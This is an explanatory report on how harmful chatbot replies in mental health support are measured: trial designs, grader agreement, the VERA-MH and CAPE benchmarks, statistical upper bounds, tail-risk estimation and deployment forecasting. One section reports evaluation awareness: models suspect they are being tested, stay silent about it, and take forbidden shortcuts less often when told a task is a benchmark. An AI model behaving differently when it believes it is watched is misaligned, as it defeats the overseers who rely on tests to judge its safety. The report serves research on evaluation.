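$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

people, where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the shares with the outcome in each group. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 give the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm. Suppose that 1% of an at-risk group would need hospital treatment for self-harm within six months, and that the safer version would cut this to 0.8%. The trial would need about 35,000 people in each group. Detecting a modest difference in average depression scores, a fifth of a standard deviation, would take only about 400 in each. Universities could run the smaller trial, but the larger one would need the cooperation of a chatbot company or a national health service.

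A second design could use the randomness in chatbots' replies. Two people in similar danger may send similar messages, and by chance one may get a harmful reply while the other gets a safe one. With users' consent, researchers could rerun each saved conversation many times on the same version of the model to estimate how likely a harmful reply had been. They could then compare the health records of people who got a harmful reply with those of people who were equally likely to get one but didn't. This wouldn't expose anyone to extra risk, but it requires saved conversations, old model versions and health records, and researchers outside the companies rarely have all three.

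Both designs estimate an average effect, so neither would show whether ChatGPT caused a particular death. Delusions are too rare for most trials, so Diel and colleagues suggest studying the chat histories of people who have had a delusional episode. The dates could at least show whether the user expressed the belief before the chatbot began to agree with it.

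## How far can the test results be trusted?

Until someone runs a study like that, most of the evidence about harmful replies will come from tests. If a chatbot fails in 5% of a test's conversations, that figure applies to people using it at home only if the test messages resemble theirs, replies that would hurt someone count as failures, different graders apply the standard in the same way, and the chatbot behaves the same way in the test as in actual use. Meeting one of these conditions doesn't make up for failing another. For example, perfect agreement among graders doesn't help if no real person would send the test messages.

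### Agreement between graders

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of replies on which two graders give the same verdict, but it overstates agreement when one verdict is much more common. If two clinicians read the same 100 replies and each calls ten harmful, but both flag only five of the same replies, they still agree on 90 of the 100.

| | Clinician B: harmful | Clinician B: not harmful |
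|---|---|---|
| Clinician A: harmful | 5 | 5 |
| Clinician A: not harmful | 5 | 85 |

They agree on 90 replies out of 100, which sounds excellent. But two people who each picked ten replies at random would both say "harmful" about 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1) and both say "not harmful" about 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9), so they would agree on 82%. The corrected figure measures how much of the remaining 18 points the clinicians gained:

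$$\frac{A_o - A_e}{1 - A_e} = \frac{0.90 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} \approx 0.44$$

Here $A_o$ is the observed agreement and $A_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Researchers commonly want a corrected score of at least 0.70. In the table, when one clinician saw harm, the other agreed only half the time, which is consistent with the low score.

The clinicians who graded replies for OpenAI agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time, but this figure is not corrected for chance agreement. If half of the replies were desirable, the corrected figure would be between 0.42 and 0.54, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

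### How VERA-MH was built and checked

VERA-MH, a test of how chatbots respond to suicide risk, comes from Spring Health, a US company that provides mental health care. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) checked an early version against clinicians. They used ten user profiles, ranging from no suicide risk to immediate danger and from guarded to open. Three models each played every profile with three chatbots (GPT-4o, GPT-5 and a preview of Gemini 3 Pro), producing 90 conversations of up to 20 turns.

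The scoring guide has five headings: noticing signs of risk, asking about them, guiding the person to human help, being supportive, and respecting the limits of a chatbot. The worst fault under each heading decides that heading's rating. Six clinicians split the conversations so that three rated each one, without knowing which chatbot it came from. Four models then rated the same conversations.

Agreement among the clinicians, corrected for chance, was 0.77. Agreement between GPT-4o as judge and the clinicians' majority verdict was 0.81. A majority verdict is easier to agree with because it is steadier than any one person's, so the higher figure doesn't mean the judge is more reliable than a clinician. When Bentley and colleagues counted GPT-4o as another grader, agreement across the whole group was 0.76, almost the same as without it.

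In the *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025), an earlier judge did much worse. It never gave chatbots the worst rating, "actively damaging", which clinicians gave 7% of the time. Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2026) report in *VERA-MH* that agreement improved when they broke the scoring guide into narrow questions, mostly with yes-or-no answers.

The clinicians all worked for Spring Health, trained together on the guide and received feedback along the way, so clinicians without that shared background would probably agree with each other less. A therapist who writes as epachesky objects in *How do we understand when AI chatbots fail* that three tests of this kind used only ten clinicians, six of them in VERA-MH, to represent the whole profession.

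### What counted as "high potential for harm"

| Rating | Clinicians | GPT-4o as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Best practice | 30.7% | 27.8% |
| Suboptimal but low potential for harm | 33.6% | 36.0% |
| High potential for harm | 23.9% | 21.8% |
| Not relevant | 11.9% | 14.4% |

The percentages in this table are shares of ratings, and each grader gave every conversation one rating per heading. VERA-MH doesn't rate single replies, so the table doesn't show what share of the chatbots' replies were harmful.

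The rating also covers much more than dangerous advice. GPT-4o gave it 98 times. In 45 cases the chatbot had not established whether the user was suicidal or unsafe, and in 50 it had not properly guided the user to help, for example because it left out a 24-hour crisis line. Only two cases involved information about possible suicide methods, and one involved a diagnosis. The omissions may well matter, since a chatbot that never asks about suicide can't find out how urgent the danger is. But the standard is based on clinical guidelines and expert opinion, and Bentley and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether scores predict what happens to users.

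A test's results can depend as much on how it combines faults as on which faults it looks for. In *Evaluating the Quality of Psychotherapy Conversational Agents*, Sobowale and Humphrey (2025) use an average, whereas VERA-MH uses the worst fault. Their framework, CAPE, has eight sections of mostly yes-or-no questions, and each section's score is the share of good answers. They played two fictional people with depression to test four popular therapy chatbots that members of the public had built on GPT-4o.

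The four chatbots scored between 0.75 and 1 for rapport and boundaries, and between 0.67 and 0.75 for monitoring and risk. The monitoring and risk score gives equal weight to whether the chatbot tracks a user's progress, notices worsening symptoms, and recommends human help when someone is suicidal. A chatbot could score 0.67 because it keeps no record of progress or because it fails to direct a suicidal person to help, so anyone choosing a chatbot would need the separate answers. All four also scored 0 for training data because nobody had disclosed the data, so that score doesn't show that the data were bad.

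### Where model judges and clinicians disagree

When most clinicians rated the potential for harm as high, VERA-MH's four model judges did the same between 77% and 85% of the time, so they missed roughly one serious fault in five. Compared with individual clinicians, GPT-4o underrated serious faults in 4.5% of comparisons and wrongly reported them in 3.9%. These errors nearly cancelled out because serious faults were so common in the test, which left GPT-4o's total close to the clinicians'. Serious faults are presumably much rarer in ordinary use, so false alarms would probably outnumber misses there.

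GPT-4o tended to score chatbots more harshly than the clinicians did on guiding people to human help, and more leniently on asking people whether they were at risk. A developer who adjusted a chatbot to raise its GPT-4o scores might end up with one that offers more phone numbers and asks fewer direct questions about risk than clinicians want.

Judges agreed with clinicians more closely when the user was in imminent danger and spoke openly about it. Agreement seemed lower for guarded users, though the groups were small. A weakness here would be worrying because chatbots also do badly with indirect signs of risk.

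GPT-4o's agreement with the clinicians was highest, at 0.92, for conversations in which GPT-4o was also the chatbot, and lowest, at 0.71, for Gemini 3. This could be because GPT-4o favours replies in its own style, or because its replies were easier to grade. The other judges showed a similar pattern, and the clinicians also agreed with each other most about GPT-4o, which supports the second explanation. Bentley and colleagues still advise against having a model grade itself. Each judge gave nearly identical ratings when it graded the conversations five times, but it could have repeated the same mistakes each time.

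The clinicians themselves sometimes disagreed. All three chose the same rating in about 75% of cases, but when two of them differed, the most common split was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm". The worst-fault rule helps explain this. For example, a chatbot might reply warmly, give a crisis line and add, "I hope you're safe right now." A clinician who accepts this as a question about safety may find no fault, while one who doesn't must give the reply the worst rating on whether it asked about risk. A single percentage for harmful replies doesn't show these disagreements, and a better model judge can't settle them.

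### Simulated users and real ones

Simulated users make it possible to test a chatbot cheaply and without involving people in crisis. Belli and colleagues estimate that testing one company's chatbot costs about $220. But their early simulated users wrote several neat paragraphs at a time, thanked the chatbot profusely and sometimes described their own state of mind between asterisks. The developers have since instructed the simulated users to write more like their characters and to end the conversation if the chatbot stops being useful.

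The clinicians who checked the simulated users gave them an average of 3.4 out of 5 for how realistically they presented as people with mental health concerns and 2.9 for how they communicated, and noticed that they tended to repeat themselves. Belli and colleagues point out that these scores are hard to interpret, because therapists mostly know how people talk in therapy, and people are usually more direct with a chatbot.

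More seriously, the simulated users often were not as guarded or as open as instructed. Clinicians' ratings of how much a user disclosed matched the intended level only 36.5% of the time, when about a third would match by chance because there were three levels. It is therefore doubtful how well the test represented people who hide their suicidal thoughts, whom it was meant to include.

In the current version of VERA-MH, 30% of the 100 profiles are at high risk of suicide, 30% at medium risk, 30% at low risk and 10% at no risk. Suicide risk is therefore far more common among the profiles than among ChatGPT's users. The developers also assigned traits such as social isolation and financial stress independently of each other, although in real life they often occur together.

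VERA-MH also evaluates only the text that a model returns, not pop-ups or follow-up by staff, so it could not have detected whether the crisis banner in ChatGPT Health appeared. Because it treats each conversation as new, it can't detect dependence that builds up over weeks.

### Messages written in distress

Short, tidy test questions may make chatbots look safer than they are. Ni, Qadir and colleagues (2026) built 2,075 messages for *Disentangling Prompt Element Level Risk Factors for Hallucinations and Omissions*, a study led by researchers at Vanderbilt University. Each message combined a person's background, a topic, a situation and a tone such as hopeless or ashamed, and some of the situations came from online support forums. GPT-4o wrote each combination as a first-person message, the open model Llama 3.3 answered it, and three people checked every answer.

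Hallucinations appeared in 6.5% of all answers and were most common in answers about medication, at 10.9%. Important information or safety advice was missing from 13.2% of all answers. For messages about crisis and suicide, 36.2% of answers had an omission but only 4.3% had a hallucination, so these answers would have scored better than average on a test that only checked facts.

Ni and colleagues then paired messages that led to failures with similar ones that didn't. Messages that led to omissions averaged 21.6 words, compared with 12.9 for their matches. They also had more subordinate clauses and more pronouns that could refer to several people. For example, someone might write, "She said he'd leave if I told him, and maybe she's right, I can't keep doing this." A model has to work out who "she" and "he" are, and may pass over the last few words, which matter most.

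The person's background made no significant difference in this comparison, but the method may have missed real differences. It also found no significant effect of topic, even though omission rates ranged from 3.7% to 36.2% between topics. The overall rates also depend on which messages the researchers chose, and other models may do better or worse than Llama 3.3.

### How updates date a result

Sobowale and Humphrey tested their four chatbots over two days in June 2024 and published the results in July 2025. In the meantime, OpenAI could have updated the underlying model, and the chatbots' builders could have rewritten the instructions, without changing the chatbots' names. Readers therefore can't tell whether the scores still apply to the current versions. The same is true of test results for any popular chatbot whose company changes its post-training, instructions or filters without announcing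 it.

The testing tools can change as well. Belli and colleagues used closed models from large companies to play users and judge replies, and they warn that these models can change without notice, even under the same version number. If a chatbot's score rises from 70% to 75% in a year, it may have become safer, but the simulated users may also have become easier to handle or the judge more lenient. Researchers can check the judge by having it grade the first year's saved conversations again. If those scores have risen too, the judge has changed.

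Open models avoid much of this because researchers can keep an exact copy. Ni and colleagues chose Llama 3.3 partly for that reason. But most people who seek support use closed products such as ChatGPT, so the most reproducible results are for models that fewer people use.

Developers may also tune a chatbot to a published test. VERA-MH generates new conversations each time, but its profiles and scoring guide are public. Belli and colleagues warn that a company could train on them or report only its best run unless an independent party checks the result. According to epachesky, at least one wellness app, Flourish, has already announced that it had the highest VERA-MH score.

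### When a model suspects a test

A chatbot may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) examined a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96% of cases, the model considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend (AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

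A model that considers whether it is being tested doesn't necessarily act on that thought. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' behaviour in safety tests with their behaviour in similar situations in real use. The models did worse in the tests. Telling them they were being tested made no significant difference, but telling them the test's purpose improved their results substantially, and giving them a false purpose made the results worse.

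Other evidence suggests that merely suspecting a test can affect how some models behave. cheema (2026) notes in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic's audit linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice by Mythos 5.2 in 43% of transcripts, with little or no indication of whether the choices became better or worse. In a small and tentative experiment, peralice (2026) found in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* that a related model, Claude Fable 5.2, took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of attempts at a task, but in only 7% when told that the task was part of a benchmark.

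A model that doesn't mention being tested may still have recognized the test. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but mentioned being tested in only 2.3% of interactions.

None of these figures comes from a test of mental health support, and the 96% doesn't show that chatbots fake kindness toward simulated users. A person typing about a bad week looks much less like an alignment test than an agent finding an unlocked password file does. But mental health tests also contain clues that they are tests, such as users who repeat themselves or messages that researchers have already published. Moore and colleagues' message about a lost job, followed by a factual question, has been public since 2025. A newer model may answer it safely because it has seen the example, but miss the same danger when it is worded differently.

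Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence of a fault even when the model suspects a simulation, so harmful replies in a test still count. Safe replies are weaker evidence because the model may have guessed what the graders wanted. But Hsu and Arnesen's results show that tests can also make a chatbot look less safe than it is, so lowering every chatbot's score would not correct the bias.

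To measure how detecting a test changes a model's replies about mental health, researchers could run the same conversations with and without a line that states the test's purpose. If the line made replies much safer, scores from the version without it would depend heavily on whether the model had detected the test. Comparing both sets of replies with replies to real users who had agreed to share their conversations would show which version was closer to ordinary use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists both simulated deployment and fixed tests among its methods.

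## Can the chance of a harmful reply be given an upper limit?

Suppose testers hold 3,000 conversations with a chatbot and clinicians find no harmful replies. The chatbot might never give one, or it might give them too rarely for one to appear in 3,000 conversations. Testers can still calculate an upper bound, which is a figure that the true rate of harmful replies does not exceed, at a stated level of confidence. The calculation is simple, but the bound only applies to conversations like the ones tested.

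### When a test finds no harmful replies

Let $p$ be the true share of conversations that contain a harmful reply. If the conversations are independent, so that harm in one doesn't make harm in another more or less likely, the chance that all $n$ are free of harm is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which such a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

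This approximation, called the rule of three, works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. For 3,000 conversations with no harmful reply, the upper limit is 0.1%. The true rate may be far lower, but if it were above 0.1%, fewer than one in twenty tests of this size would have no harmful replies.

A rate of 0.1% would still mean about 1,000 harmful conversations in every million. Testers would need about three million conversations without a harmful reply to lower the bound to one in a million.

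The risk also adds up for each user. If each conversation has a 0.1% chance of including a harmful reply, a person who has 100 independent conversations has about a 9.5% chance ($1 - 0.999^{100}$) of getting at least one. But one person's conversations aren't really independent. A man whose delusions a chatbot tends to reinforce may get harmful replies repeatedly, while most users never get one. The average rate could be the same as with independent conversations, but the harm would fall on fewer people and affect each of them more.

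The bound also assumes that the grader catches every harmful reply. If a model judge catches a share $s$ of them, the bound becomes $3/(sn)$. VERA-MH's judges caught roughly 80% of serious faults, and at that rate a bound of 0.1% rises to 0.125%.

The 80% is an estimate. If clinicians had checked the judge on 100 harmful replies and it had missed 20, its true miss rate could be as high as 28%, at 95% confidence. Using 28% would raise the bound to about 0.14%, and the overall confidence would drop to 90% because either calculation could be wrong. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) puts this kind of upper bound on the share of malicious messages that a model judge misses.

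### When a test finds some harmful replies

The usual tool is the Clopper–Pearson interval, which dates from 1934. If $x$ of $n$ conversations were harmful, the 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which a result of $x$ or fewer would happen only 5% of the time:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{x}\binom{n}{k}p^k(1-p)^{n-k} = 0.05$$

With $x = 0$ this is the same as the zero-failure formula. A lower bound comes from the same reasoning in reverse, using the chance of $x$ or more. (Researchers who report both limits at 95% confidence overall allow 2.5% for each, which makes the upper one slightly higher.)

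| Harmful conversations found in 3,000 | Observed rate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.10% |
| 1 | 0.03% | 0.16% |
| 3 | 0.10% | 0.26% |
| 10 | 0.33% | 0.56% |

A developer who finds one failure, fixes it and reruns the same 3,000 conversations can't claim the 0.10% limit in the top row, because the fix was aimed at those conversations. Claiming that limit requires 3,000 new conversations. Testers also need to decide the number of conversations in advance, since stopping as soon as the results look good makes the upper limit too low.

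### Which conversations a bound covers

A bound applies to a particular prompt distribution, meaning the range of messages a chatbot receives and how common each kind is. If the users fall into groups, the overall rate of harm is

$$R = \sum_g w_g\, r_g$$

where $w_g$ is group $g$'s share of conversations and $r_g$ is its rate of harm. Suppose 1% of conversations involve someone in crisis and 5% of those go badly, compared with 0.05% of the rest. The overall rate is about 0.1%. If the share of people in crisis doubles, perhaps because a newspaper has recommended the chatbot to lonely people, the overall rate rises to about 0.15% without any change in the model. Testers can guard against this by calculating a bound for each group separately. The overall rate can't exceed the highest of the group rates, whatever the mix.

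The choice of test messages can greatly change the result. On a set of messages about mental health, OpenAI gave the August 2025 version of GPT-5 a score of 0.273 out of 1 and the October version 0.926. OpenAI warns that the error rates do not represent average use. They are useful for comparing two versions, but the first score does not mean that ChatGPT failed most people who mentioned their mental health.

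If testers send the same message 3,000 times and get no harmful reply, the 0.1% bound applies only to that message, because nothing varied except the random choice of tokens. *BEAVER* (2025) calculates firm limits on the chance of a bad reply to each of 300 messages, then uses a Clopper–Pearson interval to bound the share of risky messages in the distribution they came from. For each of five models, it found with 95% confidence that at least 42% of messages in a distribution of adversarial messages about privacy were risky.

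If its assumptions hold, a method for calculating an upper bound on the chance of a harmful reply gives a figure that is too low at most 5% of the time. An estimate is a best guess with no such guarantee, and it may be far too low. Most of the techniques for very rare replies produce estimates.

### A bound from real mental health conversations

*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) applied the rule of three to Ash, a purpose-built tool made by Slingshot AI, where four of the paper's six authors work. Clinicians read 600 conversations drawn at random from 20,000 real ones, without seeing how the software had classified them. Six involved suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and Ash had given crisis resources in all six. With no failures in 600 conversations, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.5%.

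But 594 of those conversations contained no danger for Ash to miss. For someone who tells Ash about suicidal thoughts, what matters is how often it fails in conversations like theirs, and the sample contains only six. For those six, the upper bound on the failure rate is $1 - 0.05^{1/6}$, or 39%. That isn't enough evidence to call a chatbot safe in a crisis, though it doesn't suggest that Ash is dangerous either.

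In the rest of the audit, a model judge flagged 800 of the 20,000 conversations as possibly risky. Ash's separate safety classifier had already detected 456 of them. Clinicians read the other 344 and confirmed a risk in 80. Ash had given crisis resources in 77 of these. The other three all concerned self-harm. Stamatis and colleagues report this as 3 failures in 800, or 0.38%, but the 800 include 264 conversations in which clinicians found no risk. Among the 80 confirmed cases, the rate is 3.75%, with an upper bound of about 9.4%. The classifier had missed these 80 cases, so they were probably harder than average.

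A failure in this audit meant giving no crisis resources. A conversation with a helpline number and a harmful reply could therefore pass, so neither figure is an upper limit on the chance of a harmful reply in general. The judge caught all six risky conversations in the random sample, but with so few cases, its true detection rate could be as low as 54%. Still, this appears to be the only published upper bound of its kind for mental health support.

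### Very rare replies to a single message

Ordinary sampling is too slow to find a reply that occurs once in ten million attempts. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) describes software that searches the model's own probabilities instead. All possible replies to a message form a tree in which each branch adds one token, and the probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The software explores the branches most likely to lead to harm, guided by a pattern in the model's internal activity that differs between harmful and harmless replies. Whenever the text so far counts as harmful, the software adds the probability of that whole branch to a running total.

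The software never explores the whole tree, so the true probability of harm is at least as high as the total. This lower bound is certain and doesn't depend on luck in sampling or on whether the internal pattern is accurate. The upper bound still has to come from ordinary sampling.

The upper and lower bounds were far apart. For one request for dangerous information, a small Llama model gave no harmful replies when sampled, which put the upper bound at about 4% to 5%. The tree search proved that the chance of harm was above zero, but its highest lower bound was only about 6 in ten million. The upper bound was loose because each method had a budget of 1,000 tokens, enough for only about 70 short replies. A larger budget would have lowered it with little extra computation, so the tree search is mainly useful for showing that a model can give harmful replies even when sampling finds none.

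The method would be hard to apply to mental health support. It assumes that once a reply has become harmful, nothing that follows can make it harmless, and most of the experiments defined harm as the appearance of certain words. But a reply can't be counted as harmful for leaving out a crisis line until it ends, and a sentence that seems to accept a hopeless thought may lead into a good challenge to it. So the software could rarely count a whole branch as harmful early on, and that shortcut makes the search practical.

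Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimate the probability itself, using importance sampling. They first make an unsafe version of the model by steering its internal activity towards harm. They then draw $k$ replies from the unsafe version and correct for the fact that it misbehaves more often:

$$\hat r = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

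Here $h(x_i)$ is 1 if a model judge considers reply $x_i$ harmful and 0 otherwise, $p(x_i)$ is the probability that the original model would write the reply, and $q(x_i)$ is the probability that the unsafe version would. If the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely as the original to write a harmful reply, that reply is given a weight of 1/1,000. To keep these corrections small, the researchers blend the two models or switch back to the original after the first few tokens.

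The method's estimates matched those from brute-force sampling but needed only a tenth to a twentieth as many replies, and 500 replies were enough to estimate a chance of about 1 in 10,000. The method also worked for hallucination and sycophancy, which the researchers tested with 20 harmless but leading questions each. These tests are the closest to mental health support, where agreeing with the user is a common failure, but none of the questions came from people in distress.

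A single reply to a harmful request is weak evidence of how a model will respond over many attempts. When Llama 3.1 8B gave its most probable reply to each of 313 harmful requests, it complied with 1.6% of them. After 10,000 attempts at each request, it had complied at least once with 74%. Judge errors could account for part of this rise. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000 would flag at least one reply for about 63% of the requests, even if every reply were harmless.

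Rewording mattered just as much. For one request about spreading hostility towards foreigners, the same model's estimated chance of a harmful reply rose from about 1 in 8 million to 28% when the request was reworded without changing its meaning. An upper limit calculated for one message may therefore not hold when someone asks the same question in different words.

Importance sampling requires access to the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on ChatGPT. Its estimates can also be badly wrong without any warning sign. If the original model can cause harm in a way that the unsafe version rarely does, the estimate from a limited sample will probably be too low.

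### From tested messages to millions of others

A company may test a thousand messages and then receive a billion. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate how bad the worst of the untested ones will be. They measure the chance of a harmful output for each test message, which is informative even if no harmful output actually appears. They then look at how the highest of these chances, $p_{\max}$, grows with the number of messages $n$. On a suitable scale the growth is close to a straight line:

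$$-\log\big(-\log p_{\max}(n)\big) \approx a + b \log n$$

They fit $a$ and $b$ to the ten riskiest test messages and extend the line. Suppose the riskiest of 100 messages has a 0.01% chance of producing a harmful output, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 0.1% chance. The line then predicts about 0.6% for the riskiest of 10,000 and 2% for the riskiest of 100,000.

In one set of tests, Jones and colleagues used 900 messages to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, and 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. Over a wider range of settings this fell to 72%, and 34% of forecasts were too low. A tenfold error is large for a decision about whether to release a chatbot, and underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates. The messages asked for help with dangerous chemical and biological substances, and for most of them the researchers measured the probability of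 one particular harmful text, whereas a harmful reply to someone in despair can take many forms.

The forecast also assumes that future messages come from the same distribution as the test messages. If a company tests its chatbot on adults' messages and teenagers later start using it, the forecast may no longer apply.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) presents RARETRAP, a method that needs only the chatbot's replies and so works on closed models. It reaches a rare event through a series of less rare ones. RARETRAP sends 1,000 random prompts and keeps the 100 that produce the most extreme replies. It makes small changes to these prompts, keeping only changes that still give replies at least as extreme, until it has 1,000 prompts again. It then repeats the process with a higher threshold.

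Each round reaches a region with a tenth of the previous probability, so the final estimate is a product. The researchers tested how often models ran on for an extreme length. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, three rounds of selection reached a point where 335 of 1,000 replies ran to at least 20,000 tokens. The estimate was therefore

$$0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.335 \approx 0.034\%$$

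This took 3,700 prompts. Sending 3,700 ordinary random prompts would have produced about one such reply, too few for a useful estimate.

RARETRAP has been tested on the length and repetitiveness of replies, but not on their harmfulness. Its prompts are strings of tokens chosen with the help of a small language model, and probably look little like what a person would write. Using a different small model changed some estimates by up to a factor of 100. Eshra and colleagues therefore warn that the results do not show how common a behaviour is in real use. To adapt the method to mental health support, researchers would need a generator of realistic messages and a graded score for harm, such as the 1-to-10 scale that Weilnhammer and colleagues used.

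### Replaying real conversations with a new model

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI forecasts a new model's behaviour using real user messages, which outside researchers lack. OpenAI takes a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, removes details that identify users, and cuts each conversation off after one of the user's messages. The new model writes the next reply, and a model judge checks it for 20 kinds of bad behaviour. After release, the same judge checks the new model's real replies, so anyone with access to the data can check how accurate the forecast was.

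Because the conversations are real, they contain few signs that the new model is being tested. When researchers asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it classified about 5% of real conversations and about 5% of replayed ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of conventional test conversations.

Three of the 20 categories directly concern mental health. The table shows rates per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, which replaced GPT-5.2 in March 2026.

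| Kind of reply | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate, GPT-5.2 | Actual rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe help with suicide or self-harm | 5.5 | 5.1 | 3.7 |
| Reinforcing delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs | 3.1 | 3.5 | 5.2 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 10.6 | 12.6 | 32.1 |

These are among the few published rates of harmful replies in real use. They are low, but they are shares of all replies, including those unrelated to mental health. A rate among people at risk would be much more useful. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that about 10 in 100,000 messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and a rate of 5.2 replies in 100,000 reinforcing such beliefs does not look small next to that estimate. The two figures come from different models, users and detection methods, so dividing one by the other wouldn't give a reliable failure rate.

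For each of these three categories, assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2 would have been more accurate than the forecast, and the forecast for emotional dependence was too low by a factor of three. The method did better where behaviour changed a lot, predicting the direction correctly 84% of the time in categories where the true rate changed by at least half. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5 and the worst by a factor of ten or more. The method also can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages.

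Williams and colleagues attribute most of the largest errors to differences between the test software and the live product, which OpenAI may be able to fix. A more important weakness for mental health is that the new model writes only one reply, continuing a conversation conducted by an older model. A replay therefore can't show how the conversation would have gone if the new model had encouraged dependence from the start. However, the researchers' early attempts to simulate several replies didn't improve the forecasts. The sample also leaves out temporary chats and users who don't let OpenAI use their data, and people may well prefer those settings when they discuss suicide.

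The project does set one upper limit, on how common new kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was looking for could be. A behaviour that occurs in about 3 of every 100,000 conversations would appear about 20 times on average in the 700,000 conversations sampled after GPT-5.4's release, and almost certainly at least ten times. The audit found no new kind, so the researchers conclude that none was that common. This holds only if the audit catches everything that appears at least ten times, which they assumed but did not prove.

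Outside researchers can make similar forecasts using WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. These forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, surprisingly close to the 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's own recent data.

### Letting the model decline to answer

The methods so far measure a chatbot's behaviour without changing it. Conformal methods set a limit on the error rate and withhold answers to stay below it. Classic conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. That suits a list of diagnoses, but a chatbot sends a person one reply at a time, and that reply has to be safe.

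Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, adapt the idea to single answers. They run the model on questions with known answers and record whether each reply was right and how uncertain the model seemed. For each of several uncertainty cut-offs, they count the errors among the replies below it and calculate a Clopper–Pearson upper bound on the error rate. The software then uses the highest cut-off whose bound is under the chosen limit, and declines to answer whenever the model's uncertainty is above that cut-off.

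Strict limits require a lot of data. With ten possible cut-offs and 95% confidence overall, each bound must hold with 99.5% confidence. A cut-off would then need at least 528 accepted replies with no errors to certify an error rate below 1%. If no cut-off qualifies, the method marks the limit as unattainable. This happened often in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026), where only three combinations of model and question set qualified for a limit of 20%, and none for 10%.

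The guarantee assumes that the calibration questions and future questions come from the same distribution. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* also tested a case where they don't, applying cut-offs chosen on one question set, ARC, to another, TruthfulQA. All five models exceeded the 20% error limit, by 1 to 31 percentage points, and about half of the answers the worst model gave were wrong. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) uses a similar calibration step but makes no formal claim about its error rate, partly for this reason.

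*Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) drops this assumption and adjusts the rule as feedback arrives, even if the questions change in hostile ways. But an emotional support chatbot seldom gets feedback on whether a reply did harm.

The nearest application to mental health is in medicine. *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) tested models on medical multiple-choice questions and found that neither further training to follow instructions nor larger size consistently made them better at declining to answer. Exam questions have one right answer, whereas two clinicians may disagree about whether a reply to a grieving man was harmful.

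Another problem is that the limit covers only errors in the replies the chatbot gives, so a chatbot that never answered would meet it. Because a refusal can harm someone in crisis, a conformal method would make sense in mental health support only if the chatbot did something safe when it declined to answer, such as passing the conversation to a trained person. That step would need to be tested separately.

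### When the model or the conversation changes

An upper limit applies only to the version of the chatbot that was tested, so after any update testers need 3,000 new conversations to claim a limit of 0.1% again. A model's behaviour can also change while its name stays the same. Williams and colleagues found that rates of bad behaviour typically varied more while a single model was in use than from one model to the next, partly because OpenAI changed the instructions during that time.

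Long conversations also weaken a bound. If each reply has at least a 99.9% chance of being safe, the simplest guarantee that all 50 replies in a conversation are safe is $0.999^{50}$, or about 95%. For 500 replies it is about 61%. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) derives a tighter guarantee by modelling how a conversation moves between states and how a model's safety margin changes. The six models it tested were safer in practice than the guaranteed minimum. In mental health support the margin may shrink as the conversation goes on, as it did in Weilnhammer and colleagues' tests with users who had psychosis or mania.

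Users also react to what a chatbot writes. Most of the chatbots in Mock and colleagues' test gave in more often when a simulated teenager pushed back. An upper limit based on conversations in which every user accepts the first answer would not account for this. A user may also ask the chatbot to try again until it gives the reply they want. If each attempt has an independent 0.1% chance of a harmful reply, 100 attempts at one question carry the same 9.5% risk of at least one harmful reply as 100 separate conversations.

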